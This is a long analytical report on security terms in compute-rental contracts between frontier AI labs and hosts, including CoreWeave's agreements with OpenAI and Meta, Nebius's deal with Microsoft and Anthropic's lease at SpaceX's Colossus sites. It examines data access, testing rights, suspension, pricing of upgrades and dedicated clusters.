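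OpenAI's contract very probably counts as a "Material Project Contract" under the main credit agreement, because the loan's financial tests depend on the contract. The same rules apply if CoreWeave wants to excuse its customer from an obligation without rewriting the contract.

So lenders can block some changes, but they care about being repaid, and the amendment contains no security rules. The table shows how the two rules would probably apply.

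| Change the lab wants | Could lenders object? |
|---|---|
| Entry records, cameras or inspections, at the lab's expense | Probably not |
| Lab staff in the data hall | Probably not, unless repairs become much slower |
| A pause for building work, during which the lab doesn't pay | Probably yes |
| A right to withhold payment until the host fixes a weakness | Yes, and they could refuse outright |
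| A right to end the contract after a breach | Yes, and they could refuse outright |

The last two rights would give the lab its strongest way to enforce the others, so the lab should get them into the contract before the host borrows against it. Lenders can then price the risk or decline to lend, which may make the host reluctant to grant these rights.

Pauses are a problem because the same loan also requires the subsidiary to bill or receive, over any three months, at least 85% of what it projected from OpenAI's contract. If OpenAI stopped paying during a pause, the subsidiary would miss that threshold after about two weeks. CoreWeave can make up a shortfall with its own money, but since October 2026 it can do so for no more than three months in a row.

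A lab can still get its contract changed under these restrictions, but it should expect the banks' lawyers to read the changes. By the end of 2025, CoreWeave and OpenAI had rewritten OpenAI's first order form and then amended it twice. CoreWeave and its lenders also changed the loan, and some of the new terms refer to the second of those amendments.

### A worked example: money and time

In a hypothetical contract about the size of OpenAI's first with CoreWeave, a lab rents a cluster for five years for a total of $12 billion, or $200 million a month. The lab asks for a security upgrade that costs the host $120 million, and the host adds a 15% margin.

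- Price to the lab: $120 million × 1.15 = $138 million.
- Share of the contract: $138 million ÷ $12 billion = 1.15%.

The upgrade might instead delay the opening by two months, deferring $400 million of revenue at $200 million a month. The host still collects this money if the lab accepts a later end date, as CoreWeave's customer did in 2025. But the host may already have borrowed to buy the servers. If it pays 7.9% interest, receiving all 60 monthly payments two months late costs it about $130 million in present value, a little more than the upgrade itself.

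The lab loses the use of the cluster for two months but also puts off paying $400 million in rent. Anthropic earns slightly more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. At that rate, the cluster would have brought in about $800 million over those two months, so the delay would cost the lab roughly $400 million, almost three times the price of the upgrade. This estimate is rough because the last cluster a lab adds may earn less than the average one, or could earn much more if it lets the lab release a model before a rival does.

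Both sides should therefore prefer an expensive upgrade to a slow one. The host can usually add guards, cameras, locked cages and hardware for storing keys while it installs the servers. Changes to walls, cabling or the management network are harder to make late, so the lab should raise them before the host finishes the design. There is often still time to do this. In September 2026, for example, CoreWeave had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power but only about 1.7 gigawatts running.

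Several assumptions could reverse this result:

- If the GPUs or the grid connection are late anyway, the host can do the security work while it waits, and the delay costs nothing extra.
- If the lab has no other cluster to go to, the host need not stop at a 15% margin. It knows that waiting would cost the lab $400 million, and could charge nearly that much.
- If the contract lasts only one year, the same upgrade adds 5.75% to a bill of $2.4 billion. CoreWeave has recently started to borrow against shorter contracts, which bring it higher prices and margins.
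- If the new rules slow repairs and make 1% of the cluster unusable, the lab loses $120 million of computing over five years. A strict rule about escorting technicians could cost as much as a great deal of equipment.

Another customer could matter more than any of these. One willing to pay 25% more, about the size of CoreWeave's price rise in July 2026, would give the host an extra $3 billion over five years, compared with the $18 million profit it makes on the upgrade. In a market like that, the lab's problem is paying a competitive rent first, and then being no more trouble than the next customer, rather than paying for security.

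### Do large customers dictate terms?

A $10 billion order appears to give a customer strong bargaining power. CoreWeave warns investors that losing a top customer would harm its business, that customers may put "considerable pressure" on it to meet tight schedules, and that they may influence its products by requiring particular features. OpenAI's shares in CoreWeave and apparently generous payment terms also suggest that large customers have leverage.

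The events of 2026 fit the opposite view, that scarcity makes even large customers accept what is on offer. CoreWeave raised its prices twice in one quarter, and Intrator said customers were signing "on increasingly favorable terms", meaning favourable to CoreWeave. But these were general price rises, and CoreWeave does not publish what its largest customers pay. Agrawal told analysts that the company gives priority to strategically important customers as well as to those that bring good returns, so a frontier lab may get capacity ahead of a bank or a manufacturer.

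The two views are partly about different years. In March 2025 CoreWeave needed a large contract quickly, and by August 2026 it was choosing between customers. Both views rest on evidence about price, payment and delivery, but security terms may not follow the same pattern. A host that will not cut its price by 10% may still agree to a security upgrade that costs 1.15% of the contract's value, particularly if the lab pays for it.

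Scarcity should matter most for terms that limit what the host can do with its buildings and staff. If the lab wants a whole building, a veto over technicians or control of the management plane, the host loses flexibility to serve other customers. Money can compensate for some of that. In late 2026 a customer that could prepay billions probably had a better chance of getting such terms than one with a larger order but no spare cash. On that basis Meta and Microsoft are in a stronger position than OpenAI or Anthropic, even though Anthropic has signed the largest contracts.

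OpenAI negotiated its first CoreWeave contract at an unusually good time for a customer. Microsoft had just passed up its option, CoreWeave was about to sell shares to the public, and the order was large enough to matter to both sides. If size and timing can win a lab strong security terms, OpenAI's contract is a good place to look for them.

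## What OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave says about security

OpenAI has two master services agreements with CoreWeave. The first is dated 7 March 2025, according to a loan document that CoreWeave filed. Sam Altman and Michael Intrator signed the second, the "Bare Metal Environment" agreement, on 7 and 8 May, and CoreWeave filed it in September 2025 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The second agreement shows the terms OpenAI could get about six weeks after CoreWeave's shares began trading. CoreWeave needed the business a little less by then than it had in March, so OpenAI may have won slightly better terms in the first agreement.

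### What CoreWeave published and what it left out

The filing contains 16 pages of terms and a list of exhibits. CoreWeave left out the exhibits themselves, including Exhibit E, the "Security Standards", which probably contains most of the technical detail. It also redacted passages in the main text.

SEC rules let a company redact details that are immaterial to investors and that it keeps confidential. A company can also omit schedules if it agrees to show them to the SEC on request, as CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026) notes. A rule about who may open a server could be vital to OpenAI but immaterial to investors, so the contract may contain one even if the filing doesn't show it. CoreWeave also needed OpenAI's consent to file the terms, which OpenAI could not unreasonably withhold, so OpenAI had some control over what became public.

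In a conflict, an order form overrides the exhibits and the exhibits override the main text, so the missing documents take precedence over the published ones. Exhibit E could therefore add a right that the main text lacks, or narrow one that the main text grants.

### Access to OpenAI's data

Clause 4(a) bars CoreWeave from accessing, intercepting, using, sharing or disclosing "Processed Customer Data", which means anything that someone uploads, creates, changes or stores in OpenAI's environment. That should include weights, checkpoints, training code and users' conversations, although the contract never mentions weights. The only stated exception is legal compulsion, such as a subpoena or a binding demand from a regulator. CoreWeave must then take legal advice, notify OpenAI in writing before disclosing anything, and help it seek a court order to keep the material confidential.

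This is strict for a cloud contract because it has no exception for support or maintenance. In its managed service, by contrast, CoreWeave reserves access for "critical operations". OpenAI's agreement also denies CoreWeave any right to examine the data to see which laws apply to it. Clause 3(c) forbids CoreWeave from copying OpenAI's environment for others or working out its "underlying algorithms", which helps protect training methods as well as weights. But the clause has an exception for joint development work, and CoreWeave redacted part of it.

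A technician who copies a disk violates the clause, but OpenAI needs encryption or supervision to prevent the copying. CoreWeave's equipment also has to handle OpenAI's files, so the contract licenses the company to host, store, transfer and reproduce them in order to provide the service. The clause is probably most useful for stopping things CoreWeave might otherwise do openly, such as studying a customer's work to improve its own products.

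### OpenAI's right to attack CoreWeave's systems

Clause 4(b) makes OpenAI solely responsible for securing its environment and the data in it, unless CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes an incident by breaching the Security Standards. If an intruder stole OpenAI's weights through a previously unknown firmware flaw in a CoreWeave server, the theft would be OpenAI's responsibility as long as CoreWeave had met those standards. CoreWeave's responsibility therefore depends heavily on what the standards require, and the exhibit that contains them is unpublished.

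The same clause gives OpenAI the unusual right to probe, scan and try to break into CoreWeave's systems, and to do security research on them. The main text requires neither permission nor advance notice, though the omitted acceptable use policy might. "CoreWeave Systems" includes equipment that subcontractors use to provide the service, so the right as written extends well beyond OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI could test for itself whether an intruder in the management plane can get into its cluster. A landlord that never signed the contract could still object if OpenAI attacked its door controls.

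The right comes with conditions:

- OpenAI must promptly give CoreWeave the results.
- The results are CoreWeave's confidential information. OpenAI shares ownership of that secret only where the tested system follows OpenAI's specifications.
- OpenAI must take reasonable care not to cause a security incident.
- An outage that a test causes does not count against CoreWeave's uptime targets.

The confidentiality rule would generally prevent OpenAI from warning another lab that rents the same kind of cluster. The testing clause also doesn't oblige CoreWeave to fix what OpenAI finds. OpenAI would have to show that the flaw breaches the Security Standards, or pay for the fix as an extra.

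There is also a conflict with clause 3(c), which forbids OpenAI from decompiling or reverse engineering any part of CoreWeave's systems. Researchers often have to do this to find flaws in firmware. Lawyers could argue over which clause prevails, but OpenAI clearly takes less legal risk when it tests a network than when it reverse engineers the firmware in a network card.

### Deletion and usage statistics

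Under clause 4(f), CoreWeave must apply a "zero retention policy" to OpenAI's data, subject to the law. The details are in Exhibit E and aren't shown in the filing, so it's unclear from the filing how soon CoreWeave must wipe a disk, how it proves it has done so, or what it does with a broken drive it can no longer wipe. Broken drives are the hardest case, because hosts often send faulty parts back to the manufacturer.

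Without opening a lab's files, a host can also tell from network traffic and electricity use when the lab starts a large training run and roughly how many GPUs it needs. Clause 4(i) restricts CoreWeave to statistics about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates, capacity utilisation and security events. These statistics must not allow anyone to discover OpenAI's data or confidential information.

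Capacity utilisation is an awkward item on that list because a graph of it could reveal when a training run starts and ends. OpenAI could argue that its training schedule is confidential, and CoreWeave would then have to make some of the figures less precise or discard them. Security monitoring belongs on the list because a host that recorded nothing would be much worse at noticing intruders.

### When CoreWeave may switch the cluster off

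A host that can suspend service can ruin a training run, or threaten to do so in a dispute. Clause 2(d) limits CoreWeave to a few grounds:

- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires suspension;
- a binding demand from a regulator;
- a planned outage that both sides have agreed;
- an event outside CoreWeave's control, such as a natural disaster;
- OpenAI's failure to pay undisputed bills after notice;
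- a request from OpenAI itself, under the Security Standards.

CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately if it learns of a reason to suspend service, and must restore service as soon as possible. If the reason is a law enforcement order and OpenAI wants to challenge it, CoreWeave must cooperate. OpenAI doesn't pay for the lost service unless its own breach led to the official demand.

The list doesn't include a security emergency. If CoreWeave saw an intruder moving from OpenAI's servers towards other customers, it would apparently need OpenAI's request before it could suspend the service. This protects OpenAI from a host that might suspend service out of excessive caution or to apply pressure, but it also means that OpenAI needs someone available to make the request in an emergency.

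The danger could also come from the lab's own models. After the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, a host might reasonably want the power to disconnect a cluster that is attacking someone. Under this contract, CoreWeave could do so only if OpenAI requested it or it received an official demand, and it could not end the contract over unlawful use. OpenAI got the control over its cluster that labs generally want, but as a result nobody else can act quickly if OpenAI is slow.

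### Security standards and the price of better ones

Clause 4(g) sets the level of security included in the basic price. CoreWeave must use "appropriate" physical, technical and administrative safeguards, at least as rigorous as those it applies to its own and other companies' data. It must also follow Exhibit E and keep up with the standards of recognised bodies for comparable cloud services. The contract's examples are SOC 2, a type of audit report on a service company's controls, and ISO, the international standards organisation.

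The duty to keep up could become valuable if a recognised body adopted something like the draft SL5 standard and cloud companies began to follow it. CoreWeave would then have to do the same, arguably at no extra charge. But under this clause CoreWeave only has to match other clouds, so if the whole industry is weak against state hackers, CoreWeave can be just as weak and still comply. A good SOC 2 report shows that a company has sensible controls and follows them, which is much less than RAND's SL4 requires.

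A lab that wants more than the industry norm has to use the next part of the clause. It treats any request for stricter standards as a request for a new feature, which brings in clause 2(b). Suppose OpenAI wants hardware that caps how fast data can leave the servers holding its weights, one of RAND's SL4 measures:

1. OpenAI asks for the cap. If the Security Standards already require it, CoreWeave owes it at no extra cost. Otherwise it is a new feature.
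2. CoreWeave must supply the feature unless this is "technologically or commercially impracticable".
3. Both companies sign a further order form or an addendum. The price is CoreWeave's cost plus a margin, which it calculates in a similar way to its other fees.
4. If CoreWeave refuses and OpenAI disagrees with its reasons, they meet within ten days to agree on a reasonable alternative.

#### What OpenAI keeps

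OpenAI can use this procedure at any time during the contract, including years after signing, when a customer normally has little leverage. CoreWeave needs a reason to refuse, and inconvenience alone should not be enough.

The pricing rule helps most when GPUs are scarce. In the earlier example of a $12 billion contract, the host might otherwise ask nearly $400 million for the $120 million upgrade. The rule would hold the price to $138 million, saving the lab up to about $260 million.

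The saving is less certain than it looks, because the public text fixes neither the margin nor the meaning of "cost":

| Assumption | Calculation | Price to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 15% margin | $120 million × 1.15 | $138 million |
| 25% margin, because CoreWeave now earns more on other services | $120 million × 1.25 | $150 million |
| 15% margin, with a two-month delay counted as a cost | ($120 million + $130 million) × 1.15 | About $288 million |

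A rise in CoreWeave's margins makes little difference. It matters much more whether CoreWeave may count the cost of a delay, so a lab that copies this clause should define the term.

The contract also protects OpenAI against a decline in security. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written consent to change any "Technical Specification" defined in the order form, including any security feature OpenAI gets listed there. It can swap in similar equipment only if doing so doesn't reduce security.

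#### What OpenAI gives up

Under this clause, OpenAI accepts the existing standards as enough for the basic price and pays for anything stricter, including protection it needs only because its own models have become more dangerous. For example, the clause gave OpenAI no right to free upgrades when it classed Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026.

The bigger concession is that CoreWeave's duty depends on both companies signing a new "mutually agreeable" order form. CoreWeave can therefore accept a request in principle and then argue for months about its scope, cost and schedule. New York law governs the contract, and the state's courts generally refuse to enforce a bare agreement to agree, although the pricing formula would give a judge some basis for enforcing this one. The ten-day meeting has no arbitrator to break a deadlock, but CoreWeave redacted the end of the clause,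 which might contain a further remedy.

The published clause also sets no deadline for delivering the feature. This is a serious gap, since a delay can cost both sides more than the equipment does. OpenAI would probably get an upgrade faster by making it a condition of its next order than by suing over an earlier one.

The word "impracticable" is also likely to cause the most trouble for the most important demands. Cameras or a cap on outgoing data are fairly easy to add. But if OpenAI asked for changes to a leased building or for its own management plane, CoreWeave could reply, perhaps truthfully, that the landlord won't allow the changes or that running a separate plane for one customer makes no commercial sense.

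The wording covers equipment more clearly than people, since a right to have staff in the data hall is not obviously a "feature" of the service. But OpenAI could ask CoreWeave to follow a stricter standard that requires, for example, two approved people to be present whenever anyone opens a server. Clause 4(g) covers requests for stricter standards, whatever they contain.

A lab with enough leverage at the start should keep the clause 2(b) procedure for upgrades it can't foresee. It could attach a list of the foreseeable ones to the order form, with a price and delivery time for each.

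### Subcontractors and inspections

CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written approval, which can be an email, before it subcontracts a "Core Aspect" of the service. Clause 13(h) defines this as anything materially related to its performance. CoreWeave can give work to its affiliates without approval, and it is responsible for its subcontractors' actions as if they were its own.

CoreWeave redacted the names of the subcontractors that OpenAI had already approved. They may include landlords, because another clause refers to subcontractors' "facilities". If landlords count as subcontractors, OpenAI can reject the owner of a new building, but if they don't, it may have no say over which company guards the building. The approval clause applies to companies, so it gives OpenAI no veto over individual workers.

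OpenAI has a much weaker right to check what happens inside CoreWeave's sites. CoreWeave must provide information about its security standards on reasonable request, but the main text gives OpenAI no evident right to visit a site, see entry records or send an auditor. The definition of confidential information includes what either company learns "through inspection or observation", but lawyers often add such words as a precaution, so this is thin evidence that Exhibit E allows inspections.

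OpenAI's right to test CoreWeave's systems partly makes up for this. From its own offices, OpenAI can find a badly configured network, but not an unlocked cage or an unauthorised device. The EU Code of Practice lists regular inspections for unauthorised devices. If Exhibit E doesn't give OpenAI a right of inspection, OpenAI would have to rely on CoreWeave's reports or ask for inspections as a new feature.

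### Meta's agreement on the same points

Meta signed its master services agreement with CoreWeave in December 2023. CoreWeave filed it in September 2025, around the time of Meta's $14.2 billion order. As with OpenAI's contract, the exhibits are missing and CoreWeave redacted parts of the text. The two contracts' main texts differ in almost every clause that affects security.

| Point | OpenAI, May 2025 | Meta, December 2023 |
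|---|---|---|
| Service | Bare metal | Infrastructure, platform and container services |
| CoreWeave's access to data | Only under legal compulsion | Also as necessary to provide the service |
| Customer's security tests | Express right to test CoreWeave's systems | No express right |
| Deletion | Zero retention | On request at the end of the contract, after a recovery period |
| Usage statistics | CoreWeave's own performance only | Customer's use of the service; CoreWeave owns the statistics |
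| New features | CoreWeave must supply them unless impracticable, at cost plus margin | CoreWeave "may choose" to supply them for a fee |
| Suspension | Short list of grounds | CoreWeave's sole discretion, for certain purposes |
| Subcontractors | Approval for core work | Approval for all work |
| Encryption | Not in the main text | In storage and in transit |

The most important difference is over new features. If Meta asks for stricter security, CoreWeave decides whether the request is feasible, whether to grant it and how much to charge. In the $12 billion example, it could ask for $400 million or refuse. CoreWeave does promise not to "materially decrease" the security of the service, but that promise doesn't require it to improve security.

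CoreWeave can suspend Meta's service at its "sole discretion", but only for emergency maintenance, official orders, or the security or integrity of its own or its suppliers' systems. OpenAI's contract gives CoreWeave no equivalent right to suspend service for security reasons. The right makes sense for systems that many customers share, but CoreWeave alone decides when to use it, and Meta gets no compensation if CoreWeave is wrong.

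The clause on investigating security risks is badly drafted. It lets CoreWeave "access and disclose information to a governmental body" for several purposes, including investigating credible risks to its network and answering support requests. Support requests don't obviously involve governments, so the clause probably also lets CoreWeave look at the information itself. On a narrower reading, it covers only what CoreWeave passes to governments. CoreWeave must give Meta notice where the law allows. A lab with secret weights should not accept this wording, because an investigation gives the host's engineers a good reason to look through the lab's systems.

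Meta got better terms than OpenAI in a few places. CoreWeave needs Meta's approval for every subcontractor and must make each one expressly accept the relevant obligations. Meta can also cut off CoreWeave's access to its data if CoreWeave breaks the agreement or won't cooperate with reasonable questions about its security practices. It isn't clear how a customer would cut off access for the company that runs the disks, but a customer that held its own encryption keys could withdraw them.

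### Why the two contracts differ

The type of service best explains the rules on data. A bare metal host can promise never to touch a customer's files because the customer runs almost everything above the hardware, but CoreWeave can't easily promise that when it runs the storage and supplies the operating system. The type of service also explains the rules on statistics, since a company that manages software needs to know how customers use it. Managed services also tend to share more systems between customers, which gives the host more reason to want emergency powers and to worry about attacks by customers.

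The pricing rule, however, looks more like a result of bargaining than of using bare metal servers. CoreWeave could have kept the right to refuse new features on bare metal, or promised new features at cost plus margin in a managed service.

Contract size probably helped OpenAI here. Its May 2025 order was worth up to roughly $1 billion a year, on top of the larger contract from March. Meta was a much smaller customer when it signed. It paid CoreWeave at most about $285 million in 2024, or 15% of CoreWeave's $1.9 billion revenue that year.

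But Meta later became one of CoreWeave's largest customers, and the text that CoreWeave filed in 2025 was still the one from 2023. If a customer's size were enough to get better terms, Meta might have demanded a new agreement before its large order that September. Meta may have put better terms in the order form, which overrides the main text, and outsiders would not necessarily know.

Meta also signed earlier, during the GPU shortage of 2023 and before RAND published its report on securing weights. Its agreement refers repeatedly to standard policies on CoreWeave's website, which suggests the two companies started from an ordinary cloud contract. By May 2025 CoreWeave had more experience selling to frontier labs, and labs knew better what to ask for.

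Meta may also have wanted different terms, and it may have got most of what it asked for. In 2023 it was releasing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so it had less reason to bargain for their secrecy. Four of the eight exhibits to its agreement concern privacy or data protection, and only one concerns security standards.

#### Was Microsoft's agreement different again?

Microsoft's contract would help distinguish between these explanations, because Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer and signed early. CoreWeave probably filed it. Law Insider's *0001193125-25-044231 Sample Contracts*, a page in a contract database, lists a redacted master services agreement among the documents CoreWeave filed with its prospectus on 3 March 2025. The listing doesn't name the customer, but it can't be OpenAI, whose first agreement came four days later. Microsoft is the most likely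 candidate because of its size.

Two fragments may come from this agreement. Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from a CoreWeave contract that closely resembles Meta's. Under that clause, CoreWeave may access data as needed to provide the service, and it deletes the data on request after a recovery period. The other fragment is from a document that CoreWeave seems to have filed with the same prospectus. It requires CoreWeave to cover third parties' claims over any security incident the customer did not cause. OpenAI's clause on such incidents is narrower.

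If both fragments are Microsoft's, CoreWeave's biggest customer had looser rules on data access than OpenAI but better financial protection after an incident. That would fit a pattern in which the type of service determines who can see the data and the customer's size affects who pays. But the customer could be someone else, such as Nvidia, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The pricing rule also recurs in CoreWeave's filings. Law Insider's *Common use of Service Features Clause in Contracts* finds identical wording in two of them and an almost identical version in a third. The first two may be copies of the same contract, since BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, a list of the company's filed contracts, shows that CoreWeave filed a bare metal agreement twice. The third could be OpenAI's agreement from March 2025. If so, OpenAI probably obtained the rule when CoreWeave most needed a contract, then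 kept it in May. If the third is Microsoft's, contract size becomes a stronger explanation.

On this evidence, a lab that rents bare metal has a good chance of getting strict limits on data access and statistics, because these put little burden on the host. OpenAI probably needed more leverage to get the pricing rule, the testing right and the short list of grounds for suspension. CoreWeave has published those terms, so another lab can ask for the same ones and press the company to justify offering anything worse. Exhibit E isn't public, so the lab has to negotiate the technical standards without knowing what OpenAI got.

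## Dedicated clusters: from reserved servers to a whole building

Clauses like those in OpenAI's contract restrict what a host may do with a lab's data. Dedicated clusters instead reduce how much infrastructure the lab shares with the host's other customers, so that fewer people and systems can reach the data. A lab can reserve as little as a few racks of servers or as much as a campus.

### The degrees of dedication

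Companies use the word "dedicated" loosely. The data centre company Equinix, for example, sells a private cloud on physical servers that the customer shares with nobody, but Equinix still manages the system up to the virtualisation layer, so it runs the software beneath the customer's own. A lab therefore has to ask which layers are dedicated and whether the host can still access them.

The table shows how six degrees of dedication affect the four routes of attack that renting opens. In each row, the lab also has everything in the rows above.

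| What the lab has to itself | Other tenants | Host's management systems | Host's staff | Host's suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Off the servers, still on shared networks and storage | Open | Open | Open |
| Network and storage | Off these too | Open | Open | Open |
| Management plane | Can't reach the lab through the host's tools | Narrower, but the host still runs them | Open | Open |
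| Hall | Out of the room | No further change | Fewer people have a reason to enter | Open |
| Building | Out of the building | No further change | Fewer still, though a landlord's guards and electricians remain | Open |
| Campus | Off the site | No further change | Little further change | Open |

With reserved servers, no other customer runs code on the same machine, so none can exploit a flaw in the virtualisation software to access the lab's memory. But if the host moves servers between customers, an earlier tenant could leave altered firmware behind, and the lab's own files could still be on a disk when the next tenant arrives. Long contracts reduce these risks because servers change hands less often.

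A host can separate customers' networks with software or with hardware. With software, as in CoreWeave's managed service, a wrong setting could connect two customers' networks. That mistake is much harder to make if the lab has its own switches and cables. The lab then also has only a small number of network exits to monitor, which makes it practical to cap outgoing data, as RAND recommends for SL4.

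With a separate management plane, the systems that start, update and repair the lab's servers serve no other customer. An intruder who breaks into the host's tools through another customer then has no path to the lab. However, the host's own administrators still have one, and the separation may be incomplete. If employees use the same accounts for both the lab's management system and the host's main one, or if both systems get their updates from the same server, one stolen password or bad update could affect both. Running a second system also costs the host money and takes staff time for as long as the contract lasts.

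A dedicated hall, building or campus separates people rather than software. In a shared hall, a technician repairing another customer's rack has a legitimate reason to stand next to the lab's racks. In its own hall, the lab can question anyone who isn't working on its machines. A whole building lets the host search everyone at one door and makes it much easier to do heavy construction, such as the shielding in the draft SL5 standard. A campus adds control over fences, substations and cable routes, which mainly helps against saboteurs and eavesdroppers, though several companies may still be working on the same campus, as at Abilene.

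A lab can have a building to itself while the host manages its servers through a management plane that also runs twenty other sites. If the lab has to choose, a separate management plane is probably worth more than moving from its own hall to its own building, because an attacker in the management plane can reach the servers without entering the building.

Dedicated clusters don't reduce the risk from suppliers, and they may make some attacks a little easier. If a manufacturer knows that a batch of servers is going to a particular lab, a spy inside the manufacturer can find out too. A single-tenant building also reveals more information, because its electricity use reflects one lab's work rather than the combined work of many customers.

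### Microsoft's capacity at Vineland

Microsoft's contract with Nebius shows how little a host may publicly commit to by calling capacity "dedicated". In September 2025, Nebius (2025) announced that it would deliver "dedicated capacity" to Microsoft from a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026) summarises the more detailed account in Nebius's April 2026 annual report as dedicated GPU cloud capacity, for which Microsoft pays up to $17.4 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Neither description promises a separate network, management plane or building, so Nebius could satisfy either with reserved servers alone.

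Nebius deploys the servers, must keep them available and finances part of the equipment with Microsoft's payments. Microsoft therefore seems to be buying a running service rather than space for its own machines. If so, Nebius's technicians and administrators have much the same access at Vineland as at any other Nebius site, unless unpublished terms restrict it.

Capacity dedicated to Microsoft may also have many users, because Microsoft is a cloud provider and could divide it among its customers. A lab that rented some of it from Microsoft would have two hosts, Microsoft and the neocloud, but a contract only with Microsoft.

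#### Tranches, payments and exits

The contract's structure is more useful to a lab than its description of the capacity. Nebius is to deliver the capacity in nine tranches during 2025 and 2026. Microsoft pays 40% of the total, about $6.96 billion, upfront, but only as Nebius deploys the GPUs and makes them available. It pays the rest monthly until October 2031. If Nebius misses a delivery date or an uptime target, Microsoft can receive service credits or terminate the affected tranche.

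These triggers concern delivery and uptime, but a lab could add security to them by defining a tranche as delivered only after its own engineers have tested the network separation and checked the firmware. If the nine tranches were equal, Nebius would have about $770 million depending on each test. The lab could also prepay and still be able to withhold money.

The right to terminate a single tranche also helps. A lab that finds a weakness in one hall can reject that hall and keep the rest of the cluster, which makes its threat to terminate more credible.

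How much the threat hurts a host depends on the market. In August 2026 Nebius told analysts that it could already sell its planned 2027 capacity on the terms of its latest contracts, according to a Chinese report on the call, 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026). Customer prepayments under those contracts covered 50% to 60% of the capital spending. A host in that position might be glad to take a tranche back and resell it at a higher price.

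#### Where the project stands

Nebius delivered the first tranche in November 2025 and the second in February 2026, with seven still to come. In February it still expected to meet its commitments to Microsoft through 2026 (Quartr, *Nebius Group (NBIS) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, 2026). The town's planning board did not approve the second phase of the site until mid-August. *Vineland Planning Board Approves Phase 2 Expansion* (Scott, 2026) presents the vote as clearing the path for the Microsoft deal, which suggests that some of Microsoft's capacity depended on the approval.

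That left Nebius little time before the end of the year. In November Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported that late data centres had affected the company's results. If Vineland is one of them, Microsoft may now have a choice between credits, termination and a new schedule. It could ask for better security in return for agreeing to a new schedule.

### Anthropic takes all of Colossus 1

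In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX is a competitor as well as a rocket company, because Elon Musk had merged into it his AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the capacity as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

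No other customer should be running work at Colossus 1, which removes most of the risk of an attack on Anthropic through other tenants. Anthropic said it would use the capacity to serve subscribers to its chatbot, Claude. According to Tom's Hardware, the site mixes chip generations, which is awkward for training but acceptable for answering users' questions. The site is still sensitive because serving users exposes model weights for longer than training does.

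Musk wrote that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) also reported that xAI would keep using Colossus 2, a separate supercomputer, so the two labs appeared to have separate buildings.

That arrangement lasted about two weeks, at least on paper. According to the share prospectus that SpaceX published on 20 May (quoted in Willison, 2026), Anthropic was renting capacity at both sites, and SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic as well as hosting it, was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. The final version of the prospectus, in June, gave a total of about 325,000 GPUs, so roughly 100,000 of Anthropic's were presumably at Colossus II.

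#### What the companies have said about isolation

Neither company said anything about isolation or staff access when it announced the deal. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) covers the chips, their uses and a possible project to put data centres in orbit. Anthropic's announcement mentions secure facilities, but in a passage about expanding abroad. The blog flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Gives Your Data to Elon Musk*, which is fiercely hostile to the deal, also points out that neither company mentioned customer-held encryption keys.

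SpaceX has kept the contracts out of its securities filings. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of both companies' filings, reports that when the SEC's staff asked about them, SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts on which it did not substantially depend. So the public can't compare them clause by clause with OpenAI's contracts at CoreWeave. SpaceX has disclosed terms on price, capacity, length and notice, but not who replaces broken GPUs in Memphis, whether Anthropic's employees can enter the site, or what separates Anthropic's servers from Grok's at Colossus II.

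Anthropic may well have strong protections that it prefers not to describe, but outsiders have no evidence either way. Companies rarely publish the details of their physical security, and Anthropic would have had obvious reasons to ask for more than usual here.

### A competitor as host

An ordinary neocloud has little reason to steal a lab's weights, because it doesn't sell models and stealing from a customer would ruin its business. But SpaceX could use almost everything Anthropic keeps on its servers: the weights, the code that runs the model efficiently and the conversations with users.

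Theft ordered by SpaceX's leadership still seems unlikely. SpaceX's largest customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. SpaceX would risk losing that income, being sued and driving away other customers. An individual employee has different incentives, particularly an engineer who looks after the data centre one month and works on Grok the next. A lab in this position should ask for a rule that keeps the two groups of staff apart, with a waiting period before anyone moves between them.

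Without stealing anything, SpaceX could also learn from power and traffic readings when demand for Claude rises or when Anthropic brings a new cluster into service. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as Forlini reported, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "gain insight" into its operations that could inform their competitive strategies. The same reasoning applies at least as well to SpaceX. OpenAI got CoreWeave to accept limits on usage statistics, and Anthropic needs such limits at Colossus more than OpenAI does at CoreWeave.

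Anthropic already rented from competitors before it went to SpaceX. Google, for example, makes the Gemini models and also supplies Anthropic with computing on a huge scale. The big clouds have rented to their competitors for years and would alarm many other customers if they abused that role. But SpaceX is new to this business, and Musk has unusual influence over it. He had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal, according to *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026). The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that he put the odds of the deal surviving for two years at 80%, and that most of his doubt was about Musk rather than the contract.

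### Whether SpaceX can take the capacity back

Soon after the announcement, Musk wrote in a post that Willison reproduces that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm. The condition wasn't in the press release, and Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract.

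SpaceX hardly needs such a clause, because it can already take the capacity back with 90 days' notice, without giving a reason. The clause would matter only if it let SpaceX act faster. OpenAI's contract doesn't let CoreWeave suspend service on the grounds that it disapproves of OpenAI's models.

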